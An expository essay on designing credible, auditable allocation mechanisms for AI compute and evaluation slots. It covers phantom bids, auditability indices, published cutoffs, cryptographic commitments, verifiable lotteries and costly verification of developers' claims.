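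Changing how the supplier is paid can remove its incentive to hide blocks. A fixed fee for each delivered block does this, but a fee of 4 per block would cost 8 for two blocks when A and B pay only 6. Lovén and colleagues propose a rule that never pays out more than the buyers pay in. If the supplier's costs are known and there is a public upper limit on its capacity, the rule calculates what the buyers would have paid, minus the supplier's costs, at every capacity from the reported figure up to that limit. The supplier receives its costs plus the lowest of these amounts.

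If the supplier in the example had no costs and a limit of two blocks, it would get 6 whether it reported one block or two, so it could not gain by hiding one. The rule does not work if only the supplier knows its costs. In that case, no mechanism can be efficient, reward honesty on both sides, leave everyone willing to take part and pay for itself all at once. Counting the supplier's chips may be simpler.

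### Cheating on record and cheating that would be possible

The clearest evidence that operators exploit secret bids comes from outside AI. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions and accepted bids by post. He admitted to charging an elderly regular customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out phantom bids, which are invented to make demand seem higher. In online advertising, an industry newsletter reported in 2017 that some sellers raised their minimum prices after the bids had arrived. They could do this because neither the website nor the advertiser had all the data on the sale.

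The best-known dispute concerns Google, which runs an advertising exchange and also provides tools to the websites and advertisers that trade on it. In a lawsuit that began in 2020, Texas and other states alleged that Google secretly altered auctions it had described as second-price. They said one programme charged advertisers the second-highest bid, paid websites only the third-highest, and used the difference to help Google's advertising customers win other auctions. If so, the scheme worked like the dishonest broker's, because each side saw a price that the announced rule could have produced.

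In April 2025, in a separate case brought by the US Department of Justice, a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to sell advertising space. The ruling did not establish that Google had falsified auctions in the way the states alleged.

The evidence on compute concerns suppliers' opportunity and motive to favor some developers. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They described investments that gave cloud companies rights to a share of developers' revenue or profits and required developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute. They did not conclude that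 any supplier had broken an announced allocation rule, and privately negotiated deals have no such rule.

If cloud companies did start selling compute by auction, their other interests could undermine even a first-price auction, which is credible only when the operator wants the highest price. Suppose A bids 8.5 and B bids 7 for a block of compute, but the cloud company's own AI business would lose 3 if A got it. Selling to A is then worth 5.5 to the company, less than the 7 it would get from B. It can tell A that a rival bid more and sell the block to B at B's own bid. A cannot tell that it should have won, and B sees nothing wrong. If the company owned a large enough stake in B, that could have the same effect.

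Publishing the winning bid would expose this particular trick. If the cloud company announced the true figure of 7, A would see that it had bid more. If the company announced 9 instead, B would know the figure was false. But B might keep quiet, especially if the cloud company is one of its investors.

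## Detecting deviations when slots are assigned without payments

An evaluator that gives its slots away cannot inflate prices, but it can still move a favoured developer up the queue or make a mistake. The developers may not notice, because each sees only its own request and slot. The best evidence that this happens comes from school admissions, which use the same kinds of rules. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) reports that Chicago's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals had favoured relatives or employees' children, others did not know the rules, and some failures may only have been paperwork errors. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) reports that a new computer system in Gothenburg miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and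 made nearly 450 incorrect assignments.

### How many developers must compare notes

Suppose an evaluator has slots in March, April and May and publishes that developers will choose in the order B, C, A. B's model will be ready late, so B wants May. C and A both prefer March, then April, then May. B should get May, C March and A April. But the evaluator skips C's turn, so A gets March and C gets April.

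None of the three developers can detect the deviation alone. B got its first choice, A could assume it was lucky, and C could assume that B took March. C and A together can prove the deviation, because A chose after C and holds a slot that C preferred. B and C can also prove it, because B knows that it left March free. A and B cannot prove it, because they don't know whether C wanted April.

Grigoryan and Möller turn this into a measure. A group of developers detects a deviation if no reports by the developers outside the group could have led the announced rule to give the group's members the slots they got. The auditability index of a rule is

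max over all reports and all wrong outcomes of (size of the smallest group that detects the deviation).

A low index means that a few developers can always expose a deviation, whatever the reports were and whatever the operator did.

For serial choice, the index is 2, however many developers take part. Grigoryan and Möller prove this in *Auditability in School Choice* by considering the earliest developer in the order that got a wrong slot. Everyone before it got the right slot, so the slot it should have had was still free when its turn came, and it preferred that slot to the one it received. Whoever holds that slot comes later in the order, so these two developers are enough to prove the deviation. A queue in order of arrival works the same way if each developer has a dated receipt for its application.

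Deferred acceptance, the procedure of provisional acceptances, is at the other extreme. Suppose that A prefers March, then April, B prefers April, then March, and C wants May. The priority order, from highest to lowest, is B, C, A for March and A, C, B for April, and C has the highest priority for May. Deferred acceptance would give every developer its first choice. Instead, the evaluator gives April to A and March to B, while C still gets May.

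No two of the three can prove that anything went wrong, even if the evaluator has published its priorities:

- A and C can't rule out that B put March first. B would then have displaced A, which would have moved to April.
- B and C can't rule out that A put April first and displaced B.
- A and B know that they wanted each other's slots, but C might have put March first. C would then have displaced A at March, A would have displaced B at April, and B would have displaced C at March. C would have ended up in May anyway.

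All three developers must pool their information to see that each could have had its favourite. Grigoryan and Möller extend the example to any number of developers, so the index of deferred acceptance equals the number of participants.

| Rule | Auditability index | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Serial choice in a fixed order | 2 | Yes |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 | No |
| First-price auction | 2 | No |
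| Deferred acceptance | Number of participants | Yes, for applicants |
| Second-price auction | Number of participants | Yes |

Immediate acceptance works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Chinese college admissions use compromises between the two, in which acceptances become final after every few choices, and these are as hard to audit as deferred acceptance. An index of 1 means that a wronged developer can always detect the deviation without anyone's help. Only very rigid rules achieve this, and they can be badly inefficient. For example, an evaluator could give developer A the March slot, B the April slot and C the May slot every year, whatever they asked for.

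The index matters most to an auditor that sees only some of the records. An auditor that sees a random half of the records in a large allocation has about a one in four chance of holding the two that expose a given deviation from serial choice. Under deferred acceptance, an auditor would miss some deviations even if it saw every record but one. Proving a deviation from serial choice in court would require disclosing only two developers' reports, whereas a case about deferred acceptance might require disclosing everyone's.

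But the index describes the worst case, and deferred acceptance is often easier to audit. The rule never leaves justified envy, in which a developer loses a slot it prefers to a developer with lower priority for that slot, so those two developers can expose any deviation that creates it. The swap of March and April stayed hidden because it created no justified envy. If the priorities and rankings allow only one assignment without justified envy, two developers can expose any deviation. An evaluator can guarantee that there is only one such assignment by using the same priority order for every slot, but deferred acceptance then gives the same result as serial choice.

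Grigoryan and Möller show that small changes can also make serial choice hard to audit. For example, the evaluator might decide who chooses next based on what earlier developers picked, perhaps to give small developers a fair share of the early slots. Among such rules, only those very close to a fixed order have an index of 2.

### What a published assignment exposes

Developers that don't share information with each other may still detect a deviation if the evaluator publishes who got which slot. Sirguiado and Xie study which deviations an operator could make undetected in that case. They adapt the credibility test for auctions. A deviation that everyone can explain innocently counts as safe only if it also benefits at least one participant, and a credible rule allows no safe deviation. The swap of March and April is not safe, because it hurts A and B and benefits no one.

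When the evaluator publishes every slot and every priority, deferred acceptance is credible. A hidden deviation could not create justified envy, because the envious developer would see it. Deferred acceptance already gives each developer the best slot it could get in any assignment without justified envy or wasted slots, so a hidden deviation can only make developers worse off. This protects developers from an evaluator that wants to favour one of them, but not from mistakes or from an evaluator that delays A and B to help a company outside the queue.

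Top trading cycles is a rule that lets developers trade their priorities. Each developer points to the slot it likes best, and each slot points to the developer with the highest priority for it. The pointers always form at least one closed loop. Each developer in a loop takes the slot it points to and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining slots. The rule is strategy-proof and efficient, but it can leave justified envy.

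Suppose the priorities are the same as before, but C now ranks the slots March, May, April. A points to March, March to B, B to April and April to A, so A and B trade and get their first choices. C gets May, although it wanted March and had higher priority there than A. Deferred acceptance would respect C's priority by giving A April, B March and C May, but A and B would both want to swap.

If the evaluator announced deferred acceptance but secretly let A and B swap, detection would depend on what developers can see. If each sees only its own slot, nobody has grounds to object, because C can suppose that it lost March to B. If the evaluator publishes the assignment, C sees that A has March and knows that something is wrong. Under top trading cycles, the evaluator couldn't secretly favour anyone here, even if each developer saw only its own slot. Only C could gain, and giving C March would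 leave A or B with a slot it likes less than the one for which it has top priority, which that developer would notice.

Sirguiado and Xie prove that this holds generally. When participants see only their own result, top trading cycles is strictly more credible than deferred acceptance, which allows a safe deviation whenever top trading cycles does, and sometimes when it doesn't. When participants see everyone's results, the ranking reverses. For example, suppose that B's first choice is May and its second is April. Under top trading cycles, B and C should now trade, so that C gets March, B gets May and A gets April. The evaluator could instead give A March, B April and C May and publish the result. B would suppose that C had wanted May, and C would suppose that B had wanted April and traded with A. Under deferred acceptance, C would detect the deviation, because it would know that A could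 not have beaten it to March.

Deferred acceptance is also more credible than immediate acceptance, whatever participants can see, even though immediate acceptance has a much lower auditability index. Under immediate acceptance, priorities count only among developers that apply for a slot in the same round. A developer that sees a lower-priority rival in the slot it wanted can often assume that the rival applied in an earlier round, and would have to ask the rival to check. An evaluator that expects developers not to share information with each other should therefore give more weight to credibility than to the index.

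### One lottery or several

Evaluators with no good reason to rank developers may use a lottery instead. If one draw sets the order for every slot, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles give the same result as serial choice, so all three are equally credible. If each testing team holds its own draw and has no other priorities, top trading cycles is strictly more credible than deferred acceptance, no matter how much of the assignment the evaluator publishes.

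In either case, publishing the assignment without the lottery results is not enough. In the example of the skipped turn, if C knows it was second but not where A and B were, it sees A in March and B in May and can only assume that A was first. If the evaluator also publishes the order, C can see that A came last. The order must also come from a fair draw, which needs separate proof. In 2017, the school chancellor of Washington, D.C., bypassed the city's school lottery to place his own daughter.

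Reserved slots and caps also differ in how well they expose favouritism. An evaluator with ten slots could reserve four for small developers or allow large developers at most six. Large developers can take reserved slots that small developers don't want, but under the cap those slots stay empty. Deferred acceptance is credible with either rule when the evaluator publishes the whole assignment. If the evaluator publishes only the small developers' slots, to show that it has supported them, Sirguiado and Xie's results for minority reserves and quotas in schools imply that the reserve is strictly more credible than the cap.

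### Auditing by comparing outcomes

Pycia and Ünver's theorem linking auditability to group strategy-proofness uses a different definition of auditability from Grigoryan and Möller's. Pycia and Ünver's auditor needs only one alternative outcome to compare with the actual one, but may have to ask every developer which it prefers. Grigoryan and Möller count how many developers must share what they know, so a rule can be easy to audit under one definition and hard under the other.

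Pycia and Ünver's *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* connects its version of auditability to non-bossiness. A rule is non-bossy if no developer can change another's slot without changing its own. Every auditable rule is non-bossy, and every strategy-proof, non-bossy rule is auditable. Deferred acceptance is bossy. In the swap example, C gets May whether it ranks May or March first, but its ranking determines which slots A and B get, so A and B could not prove the swap without C.

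Top trading cycles is non-bossy and strategy-proof, so it counts as auditable in Pycia and Ünver's sense. But its auditability index is 2 only when at most two developers at a time hold the top priorities for all remaining slots. Serial choice does well by both measures, which gives an evaluator a strong reason to prefer it.

### Cutoffs and choosing in steps

School authorities can help applicants check their results without revealing anyone's ranking. Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish verifiability, which lets an applicant confirm that their own result is correct, from transparency, which also lets them confirm that the authority used the promised procedure. Hakimov describes transparency as ruling out a corrupt designer who switches the rule or gives applicants false information.

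Published cutoffs achieve verifiability. A cutoff is the lowest priority score that earned a place. Under deferred acceptance, a developer should hold its favourite among the slots whose cutoffs it meets. Suppose the priority scores for March are 90 for B, 80 for C and 60 for A, and those for April are 90 for A, 80 for C and 60 for B. If the evaluator swaps A and B as before, it can truthfully publish a cutoff of 90 for both months. A sees that its 60 was too low for March, and B that its 60 was too low for April. Both results pass the check even though the evaluator did not follow the rule.

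Hakimov and Raghavan's other remedy is to let applicants name one school at a time over several stages, instead of submitting a full ranking. They call such procedures "single-school" ("predictable" in an earlier version). Applicants learn from what happens to them at each stage, which also achieves verifiability. The main result is that cutoffs and single-school procedures together achieve transparency.

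The swap shows how the two can work together if the evaluator publishes updated cutoffs after every round. In the first round, A names March, B names April and C names May. To carry out the swap, the evaluator must reject A from March and show that a stronger applicant holds that slot. It must also show April and May as taken, because B and C have just named them and each would object if its slot appeared empty. But A holds none of the three slots and has only two rivals, so it knows that the cutoffs are false.

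Hakimov and Raghavan report strong support for these solutions in a laboratory experiment and show how to apply them to top trading cycles, deferred acceptance and immediate acceptance. Evaluators should be more cautious because laboratory participants, unlike AI developers, have no product launches to keep secret.

### With only five developers

In a school with 200 places, the cutoff reveals almost nothing about any one pupil, but when a slot has a single place, the cutoff is the holder's own score. If the scores are public, readers can identify the developer from the cutoff, and the month of its test suggests when it plans to release its model. If the scores are private and measure how capable or dangerous an unreleased model appears to be, four rivals who see a published cutoff of 90 learn that someone has a model worth testing urgently, and they can probably guess who because there are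 so few candidates.

An evaluator can limit the sensitive information that cutoffs reveal by basing priority on something harmless to disclose, such as a lottery number or the application date. It can also group slots, for example by offering three places in the first quarter instead of one each month, so that the cutoff shows only the lowest of three scores. But the cutoff would then not reveal whether the evaluator had favoured a developer by testing it in January instead of March.

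Pooling information would avoid the need for publication, but rivals have little reason to do it. The auditability index counts how many developers must cooperate but doesn't measure their willingness. If each of five developers agreed to share its records with probability 1/2, independently of the others, a given pair would agree a quarter of the time and all five about 3 percent of the time. For serial choice, a quarter is probably too high, since the pair in Grigoryan and Möller's proof consists of the developer that lost a slot and the developer that holds it. When the evaluator skipped C, the holder was A, which had gained from the deviation. B could have helped C instead, but only because B was the only developer ahead of C. If C had been fourth in the order, it would have needed all three developers before it to confirm that they had left March free.

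Members of the public sometimes contribute to such checks. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, Marian used crowdsourcing to study New York's school admission lottery. A family reveals very little by sharing its child's lottery number, but a developer that shares its preferred test dates reveals its release plans.

A confidential auditor is therefore more realistic than a pact among rivals, and with five developers it can examine every record. The auditor should get the rankings directly from the developers, because an evaluator that wrongly gave A the March slot could also have altered C's ranking in its own files.

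## Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and public lotteries

A confidential auditor can check every record, but developers have to trust it with their bids and release plans. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recall a case where such trust was broken. The poet Goethe wanted to know how much his publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher could then offer exactly that amount. Cryptography can replace part of this trust by letting an operator prove that it followed its rule while keeping bids, priorities or even the rule itself secret.

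### Sealed bids and fines

The basic tool is a commitment, a sealed digital message that hides its content and that the sender cannot change later. In one common scheme, a developer with bid m picks a random number r and sends

c = gᵐ · hʳ,

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. Because r is random, c reveals nothing about m. To open the commitment, the developer sends m and r, and anyone can recompute c. To open it as a different bid, the developer would have to solve a problem that is believed to be out of reach for ordinary computers.

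Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, use commitments to stop an operator from inventing bids after it has seen the real ones. If all developers' values come from the same distribution, their auction works like this:

1. Each developer seals its bid and sends it to the operator, which forwards all the sealed bids to every developer.
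2. Each developer opens its bid, and the operator forwards the opened bids to everyone.
3. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest opened bid or the minimum price, whichever is greater.
4. Any bidder that left its bid sealed pays a fine to the winner.

No one can collect a fine from a bidder that does not exist, so in practice every bidder has to put down a deposit first. Lovén and colleagues describe the auction with this deposit requirement.

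The fine is necessary because the operator can still seal phantom bids before it sees the real ones, then open only those that help it. In an example from Ferreira and Weinberg, a single real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest operator sets a minimum price of 1 and earns 1. A dishonest operator also seals a phantom bid of 2, which it opens to collect 2 if the real bid is 2 and leaves sealed to collect 1 if the real bid is 1, earning 1.5 on average.

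With a fine of 1, the trick is no longer profitable. When the real bid is 1, the operator can leave the phantom bid sealed, collect 1 and pay it as a fine, or it can open the phantom bid and sell nothing. Either way it earns 0, so its average falls back to 1. Requiring everyone to open their bids, instead of fining those who don't, would let a computer failure or a malicious bidder halt the auction. Starting again would be worse, since the operator would already know some of the real bids.

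The size of the fine needed depends on what developers might be willing to pay. A fine above the highest possible value always works, because the operator would lose money on every sale in which it hid a phantom bid. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a smaller fine is enough if values have a monotone hazard rate. This means roughly that as the price climbs, a remaining bidder becomes more likely to drop out at the next small increase. The fine can then equal the revenue-maximising minimum price, however many bidders there are.

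In the earlier example, where values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, that fine is 6. Suppose the operator seals phantom bids of 9 and 11, and A, B and C then open bids of 10, 8 and 5. The operator can open the 9 and hide the 11, so A pays 9 instead of 8. But the operator then owes A the fine of 6 and keeps only 3.

No fine deters the operator from cheating under every distribution of developers' values. Suppose the chance that a developer values the block at x or more is 1/x, for every x above 1. With one such developer, an honest operator earns 1 on average. Ferreira and Weinberg's construction, which uses five enormous phantom bids, earns the operator at least 4.6 on average, whatever the fine. The developer rarely outbids even the lowest phantom, so the operator rarely pays a fine, and the occasional sale brings a huge price. For distributions between these two cases,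 a fine that rises with the number of bidders can make the gain from cheating as small as the designer likes, though not always zero.

Developers have finite budgets, so a large enough fine always exists. But if one developer could pay a hundred times more than the others, a deposit big enough to cover that fine would keep the others out. The method therefore suits a sale among developers of similar size better than one that includes both a very large company and several startups.

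The scheme also lets people derive one sealed bid from another. Anyone who multiplies the sealed message c by g² gets a sealed bid exactly 2 higher, without knowing the amount. An operator could similarly create a phantom bid just below A's and open it once A had opened its own. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore assume a scheme that prevents this, which designers can achieve by adding digital signatures.

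The auction does not disprove the trilemma for sealed auctions, because it takes two rounds. Developers must receive one another's sealed bids before anyone opens them, which can't happen in a single round. The auction is also credible only against operators with limited computing power, since an operator with unlimited power could open a phantom bid as any amount. Honesty is a developer's best strategy only if its rivals also bid and open their bids honestly. A rival could, for instance, bid an absurd sum and withdraw it only if the developer's sealed message had a particular form.

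Lovén and colleagues report that Ganesh and Zhang have extended the auction to sales with several winners, if the possible sets of winners form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a possible set is also possible, and if one possible set has more members than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one. A sale of ten blocks, one per developer, with at most six for established developers, meets this condition. The earlier sale of 100 racks does not, because B and C, which need 50 each, can win together, but neither can join A, which needs 60. The auction is not credible beyond matroids, so it does not cover large training runs of different sizes.

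Every developer sees every bid at the end of the auction, so colluders can use the bids to check on one another, as they can whenever bids are published.

### Proofs about a secret rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti and colleagues use such proofs to hide the rule instead of the bids. The operator first publishes a commitment to a complete description of its rule, and proves that the rule rewards honesty and that no honest participant can lose by taking part. Participants then report their preferences openly. Finally, the operator announces the outcome and proves that the rule produces it from those reports, without ever having to publish the rule.

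For example, suppose a cloud company is selling a block of compute in a second-price auction and wants to keep its minimum price of $12 million secret, because the figure might expose its costs. Prices are whole millions from 0 to 15, so the company can write 12 as the four binary digits 1100. It seals each digit separately by raising g to a secret random power if the digit is 0, or h if the digit is 1. The results look alike either way. The company knows which power of the base it used gives each result, but it cannot work out which power of the other base would give the same result, so it cannot later change a digit.

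A, B and C now bid 10, 8 and 5. There is no sale, and the company has to prove that its minimum is at least 11, which is 1011 in binary. A four-digit binary number is at least 1011 exactly when three things are true:

- its first digit is 1
- its second or third digit is 1
- its second or fourth digit is 1.

For each line, the company proves that it knows a power of h that gives at least one of the sealed digits named there. A procedure from 1994 lets it prove this without revealing which digit. The developers learn only that the minimum lies between 11 and 15.

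If the minimum were 9, the company would reveal it, and A would pay 9. If the minimum were 6, the company would prove that it was no higher than B's bid of 8, and A would pay 8 without learning the minimum. In both cases the company fixed the minimum before seeing any bids, so it could not raise the minimum afterwards, as some sellers of online advertising reportedly did.

A second-price auction rewards honesty whatever its minimum price, so this example needs no proof of that, but other rules do need one. In another example from Canetti and colleagues, a buyer pays s₁ for a one-half chance of getting the item, and s₁ + s₂ to get it for certain. The buyer gets nothing if half its reported value is below s₁, the one-half chance if that figure is at least s₁ but below s₂, and the item for certain otherwise. Suppose s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 4. A buyer that values the item at 11 gets nothing if it reports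 honestly, because half of 11 is below 6. If it claims a value of 12, it gets the item for 10 and gains 1. Honesty is always best if and only if s₁ is no greater than s₂, so the seller only has to prove that inequality, again without revealing either price.

The same approach works for any rule that a computer can run. Canetti and colleagues mention that an operator could hide whether it is using serial choice, deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. It would be more useful for an evaluator to publish the procedure and hide only the priority scores. In the earlier example of the secret swap under deferred acceptance, an evaluator that had committed to its priorities in advance could not have produced a valid proof for the swapped outcome, and it would not have had to publish revealing cutoffs.

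The developers' rankings would still be public, which would reveal some of their release plans. An earlier version of the paper described an extension that hides participants' reports too. But hiding them without a trusted intermediary makes the procedure longer and gives participants more ways to threaten one another, which weakens the case for reporting honestly.

Participants also learn only the properties that the operator chooses to prove. A proof that a hidden rule is strategy-proof does not show that the rule is fair, since a rule that always lets developer A choose first is also strategy-proof. Developers or a regulator would have to insist on further proofs, such as a proof of equal treatment. For a public programme, it is probably better to publish the rule and hide only its sensitive inputs.

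Simple cases should need little computing power. Canetti and colleagues say their examples can run on the buyer's and seller's smartwatches. Their method for arbitrary rules needs more complex cryptography. The simple examples would also need replacing if quantum computers became powerful enough to solve the mathematical problem that keeps them secure. Most developers could not check the mathematics themselves, so they would rely on software that independent experts had examined, as people do when a browser encrypts their messages.

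### Computing with secret bids

Secure multiparty computation keeps participants' inputs secret under a public rule. Several servers calculate the result together, and none of them sees anyone's input.

Suppose developers A, B and C need 80, 60 and 60 racks and want to know their total without revealing their individual needs. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to that number, ignoring the thousands digit, and sends one part to each of three servers.

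| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum without thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 305 | 363 | 80 |
| B | 250 | 700 | 110 | 60 |
| C | 91 | 528 | 441 | 60 |
| Server's total | 753 | 533 | 914 | 200 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to 200, but even if two servers pooled everything they had received, they could not work out A's number. Finding the highest bid takes more steps because the servers have to exchange messages to compare hidden numbers.

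Canetti and colleagues point to an early practical use, a January 2008 auction in which Danish farmers traded contracts for supplying sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only beet processor. Danisco could have learned from a farmer's bids how profitable the farm was, and might have used that in later negotiations. Danisco, the growers' association and a group of researchers therefore ran the computation jointly. Bogetoft and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 1,200 farmers took part and that the computation took about half an hour.

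A compute auction could copy this arrangement, with servers run by the cloud company, a representative of the developers and a public institute. Half an hour would be no problem for a sale held a few times a year. In a second-price auction, the winner would still learn the second-highest bid from the price it pays.

Ferreira and Weinberg doubt that such methods solve the problem of phantom bids. Many of the protocols assume that most participants are honest, but an online operator can create thousands of fake bidders. The Danish arrangement avoids part of this problem because organisations with opposed interests run the servers and bidders cannot add servers of their own. However, the servers would still process a phantom bid like any other.

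### Lotteries that nobody can steer

An evaluator that lets developers choose slots in turn may need to draw the order by lot. Walsh (2023) points out in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* that it is inherently difficult to show that a single random draw was fair. If the evaluator announces that its computer put developer A first, developers B and C cannot check the draw. Walsh suggests letting the participants supply the randomness.

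Suppose developers A, B and C each choose 0, 1 or 2 and publish a commitment to that number. Once all three commitments are public, the developers open them, add up the numbers and divide the total by 3. If the remainder is 0, A chooses its slot first; if it is 1, B does; if it is 2, C does. For example, if A chose 2, B chose 0 and C chose 1, the total is 3 and the remainder is 0, so A goes first.

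One honest participant is enough to make this fair. If A and B conspire and their numbers add up to 2, C's choice of 0, 1 or 2 gives a remainder of 2, 0 or 1. Each developer therefore still has a 1/3 chance of going first if C chooses at random. To draw a complete order, the developers can choose numbers from 0 to 5 and divide the sum by 6, with one remainder for each possible order.

The last developer to open its number can bias the draw. Suppose C has committed to 1, and a missing number counts as 0. Once A and B have opened theirs, C can work out who will go first if it opens its number and who will go first if it doesn't. C wins by opening its number when the sum of the other two leaves a remainder of 1, and by withholding it when the sum leaves a remainder of 2. This doubles its chance of going first to 2/3. If the evaluator instead repeated the draw whenever a number was missing, C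 could force a repeat every time it was about to lose.

The evaluator could make a silent developer forfeit a deposit or its place in the draw. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026) note in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* that penalties work only if they exceed the gain from manipulation, which is not always the case. An early test before a major product launch may be worth more than any deposit a small developer could afford. Losing its place would stop C from winning by staying silent, but C might still stay silent to deny A the first slot if it fears A more than its other rival.

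A delay function removes the temptation by making the result slow to compute, even on a fast machine, but quick to check. If the calculation takes an hour and developers have ten minutes to open their numbers, C has to decide whether to open its number before it can know which choice helps it.

A public randomness beacon avoids the problem differently, because developers supply no numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, runs a beacon that publishes fresh random numbers. An evaluator could announce in March that the beacon's number at noon on 1 April will decide the order. Before then, it would also have to publish the list of applicants and the formula for turning the number into an order. Otherwise, it could see the number and then pick a formula that gave the order it wanted. Developers would have to trust whoever runs the beacon.

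Ferreira and colleagues combine participants' numbers with the digital fingerprint of a future block on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If a participant does not open its sealed message to reveal its number, the system uses the sealed message itself instead. Participants must decide whether to open their messages before the block exists, so they cannot tell which choice would help them. In 10,000 test lotteries with five participants, the winners were spread evenly enough to pass a standard statistical test. This is evidence that the draw is even, but not that it resists manipulation. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough influence over which blocks the ledger accepts could still affect the result.

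### What schools and citizens' panels add

New York City tells families their school admissions lottery numbers, according to *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), whereas Toronto did not disclose them when it introduced lotteries for specialised programmes, which made applicants' chances harder to predict. Huang and Zhang (2025), in *Making school choice lotteries transparent*, argue for revealing the result of the draw before applicants submit their preferences, especially if they may list only a few schools. If an evaluator let each developer name only two months, a developer that knew it would choose last could name two unpopular ones instead of wasting its choices on March and April. Drawing the order first also helps verification, because an evaluator that has not yet seen the rankings cannot search for an order that favours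 a particular developer.

A lottery may also have to satisfy quotas. Citizens' assemblies, for example, draw panels from volunteers and may need a certain number of women or of people without a degree. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, note that widely used algorithms make volunteers' chances as equal as possible, but that many different lotteries give the same individual chances, so which lottery takes place depends on the details of the software. De Azevedo and Gölz instead choose uniformly among all panels that satisfy the quotas. The quotas alone determine this lottery, so the organisers have no further choices that could favour anyone.

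An evaluator with few applicants could do this by hand. Suppose three large developers and two small ones apply for three slots, and at least one slot must go to a small developer. Ten sets of three are possible, and only the set with all three large developers breaks the quota. The evaluator can publish a numbered list of the other nine sets and draw one number. Each small developer is in six of the nine sets, so its chance is 2/3, and each large developer is in five, so its chance is 5/9. If the evaluator wants every developer to have a 3/5 chance, a second algorithm from the same paper finds the most random lottery with those chances.

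For larger draws, the number of valid panels is very large, but the simpler algorithm could still draw uniformly in 78 of 86 real cases. It failed only where there were unusually many quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz also show how organisers can hold the final draw as a physical lottery, which people can watch without understanding the software. Kung, Lee and colleagues (2023) address the same concern in *Designing a User-centric Verifiable Lottery Interface*, which studies how to present a cryptographic lottery for university courses so that users can see what it guarantees.

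### False inputs

A valid proof shows that the outcome was computed correctly from the inputs, but the inputs may be incomplete or fake. It would not expose the supplier in the earlier example that hid one of its two blocks, and a phantom bidder that pays its deposit and opens its bid passes every cryptographic check. Lovén and colleagues therefore require messages to be signed by a participant on a published list. This keeps out unregistered phantoms but not a registered bidder that the operator secretly controls.

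Priority scores have the same weakness. Walsh describes a 2012 scandal in Germany in which investigators found that doctors had exaggerated the severity of their patients' illnesses to move them up organ waiting lists. Dozens of patients received organs ahead of others, and donations fell by around 30 percent the following year. A cryptographic proof could have confirmed that each organ went to the patient the rule ranked first, but it would not have exposed the false entries in the medical records. Finding those required comparing the records with the patients' actual condition.

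## Checking developers' claims and use of compute, and penalising false ones

An operator can check some of AI developers' claims, as investigators checked the German doctors' entries. It can count a developer's chips, measure how many hours they run, and ask to see a model before booking time to test it. But it cannot check how much a developer would give up to be tested in March instead of April.

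An operator can therefore base its allocation on checkable facts as much as possible. A government institute might give its next evaluation slot to the developer whose model seems most dangerous or is closest to release, regardless of how badly each developer wants it. But checks take money and expert time, so the institute needs to know the minimum number needed to keep developers honest.

### One slot and a costly check

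Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, solved this problem for a single item and no payments. Every applicant wants the item, and each knows something the operator doesn't, namely how much the operator would gain by choosing it. How much the applicant itself would gain plays no role. The operator can pay for a check that reveals an applicant's true figure. The best rule singles out one applicant as the favourite and sets a threshold:

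1. Each developer reports its figure, and the operator subtracts the cost of checking that developer.
2. If every developer except the favourite is below the threshold, the favourite gets the slot and the operator checks nobody.
3. If any of the others is above the threshold, the operator checks whichever developer has the highest net figure, which may be the favourite.
4. That developer gets the slot if the check confirms its report. If not, the slot goes to someone else.

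Suppose an institute rates the usefulness of testing a model from 0 to 10 and considers every rating equally likely. Checking developer A costs the equivalent of 1.25 points because its systems are complicated, while checking B or C costs 0.2. The best rule then makes A the favourite, with a threshold of 3.75. If A reports 6, B 7 and C 3, their net figures after subtracting the checking costs are 4.75, 6.8 and 2.8. B has the highest net figure and is above the threshold, so the institute checks B and gives it the slot. If B had reported 3.5, A would have got the slot without a check.

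If the checks are accurate, no developer can gain by lying. B and C can win only after a check, which would expose a false report. A can win without a check only when B and C are both below the threshold, and in that case its own report makes no difference. This is true whatever the others report, so the rule is strategy-proof.

To find the threshold, the institute looks for the number t* at which

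E(t) = E(max(t, t*)) − c,

where t is the developer's unknown rating, c is the cost of checking it and E stands for the average. The left side is what the institute expects if it gives the developer the slot unseen. The right side determines when a rival is good enough to make a check worthwhile. With ratings from 0 to 10, t* is the square root of 20c, which is 5 for A and 2 for B and C. Subtracting the cost of the check leaves 3.75 for A and 1.8 for the others. The developer with the highest result becomes the favourite, and its result becomes the threshold.

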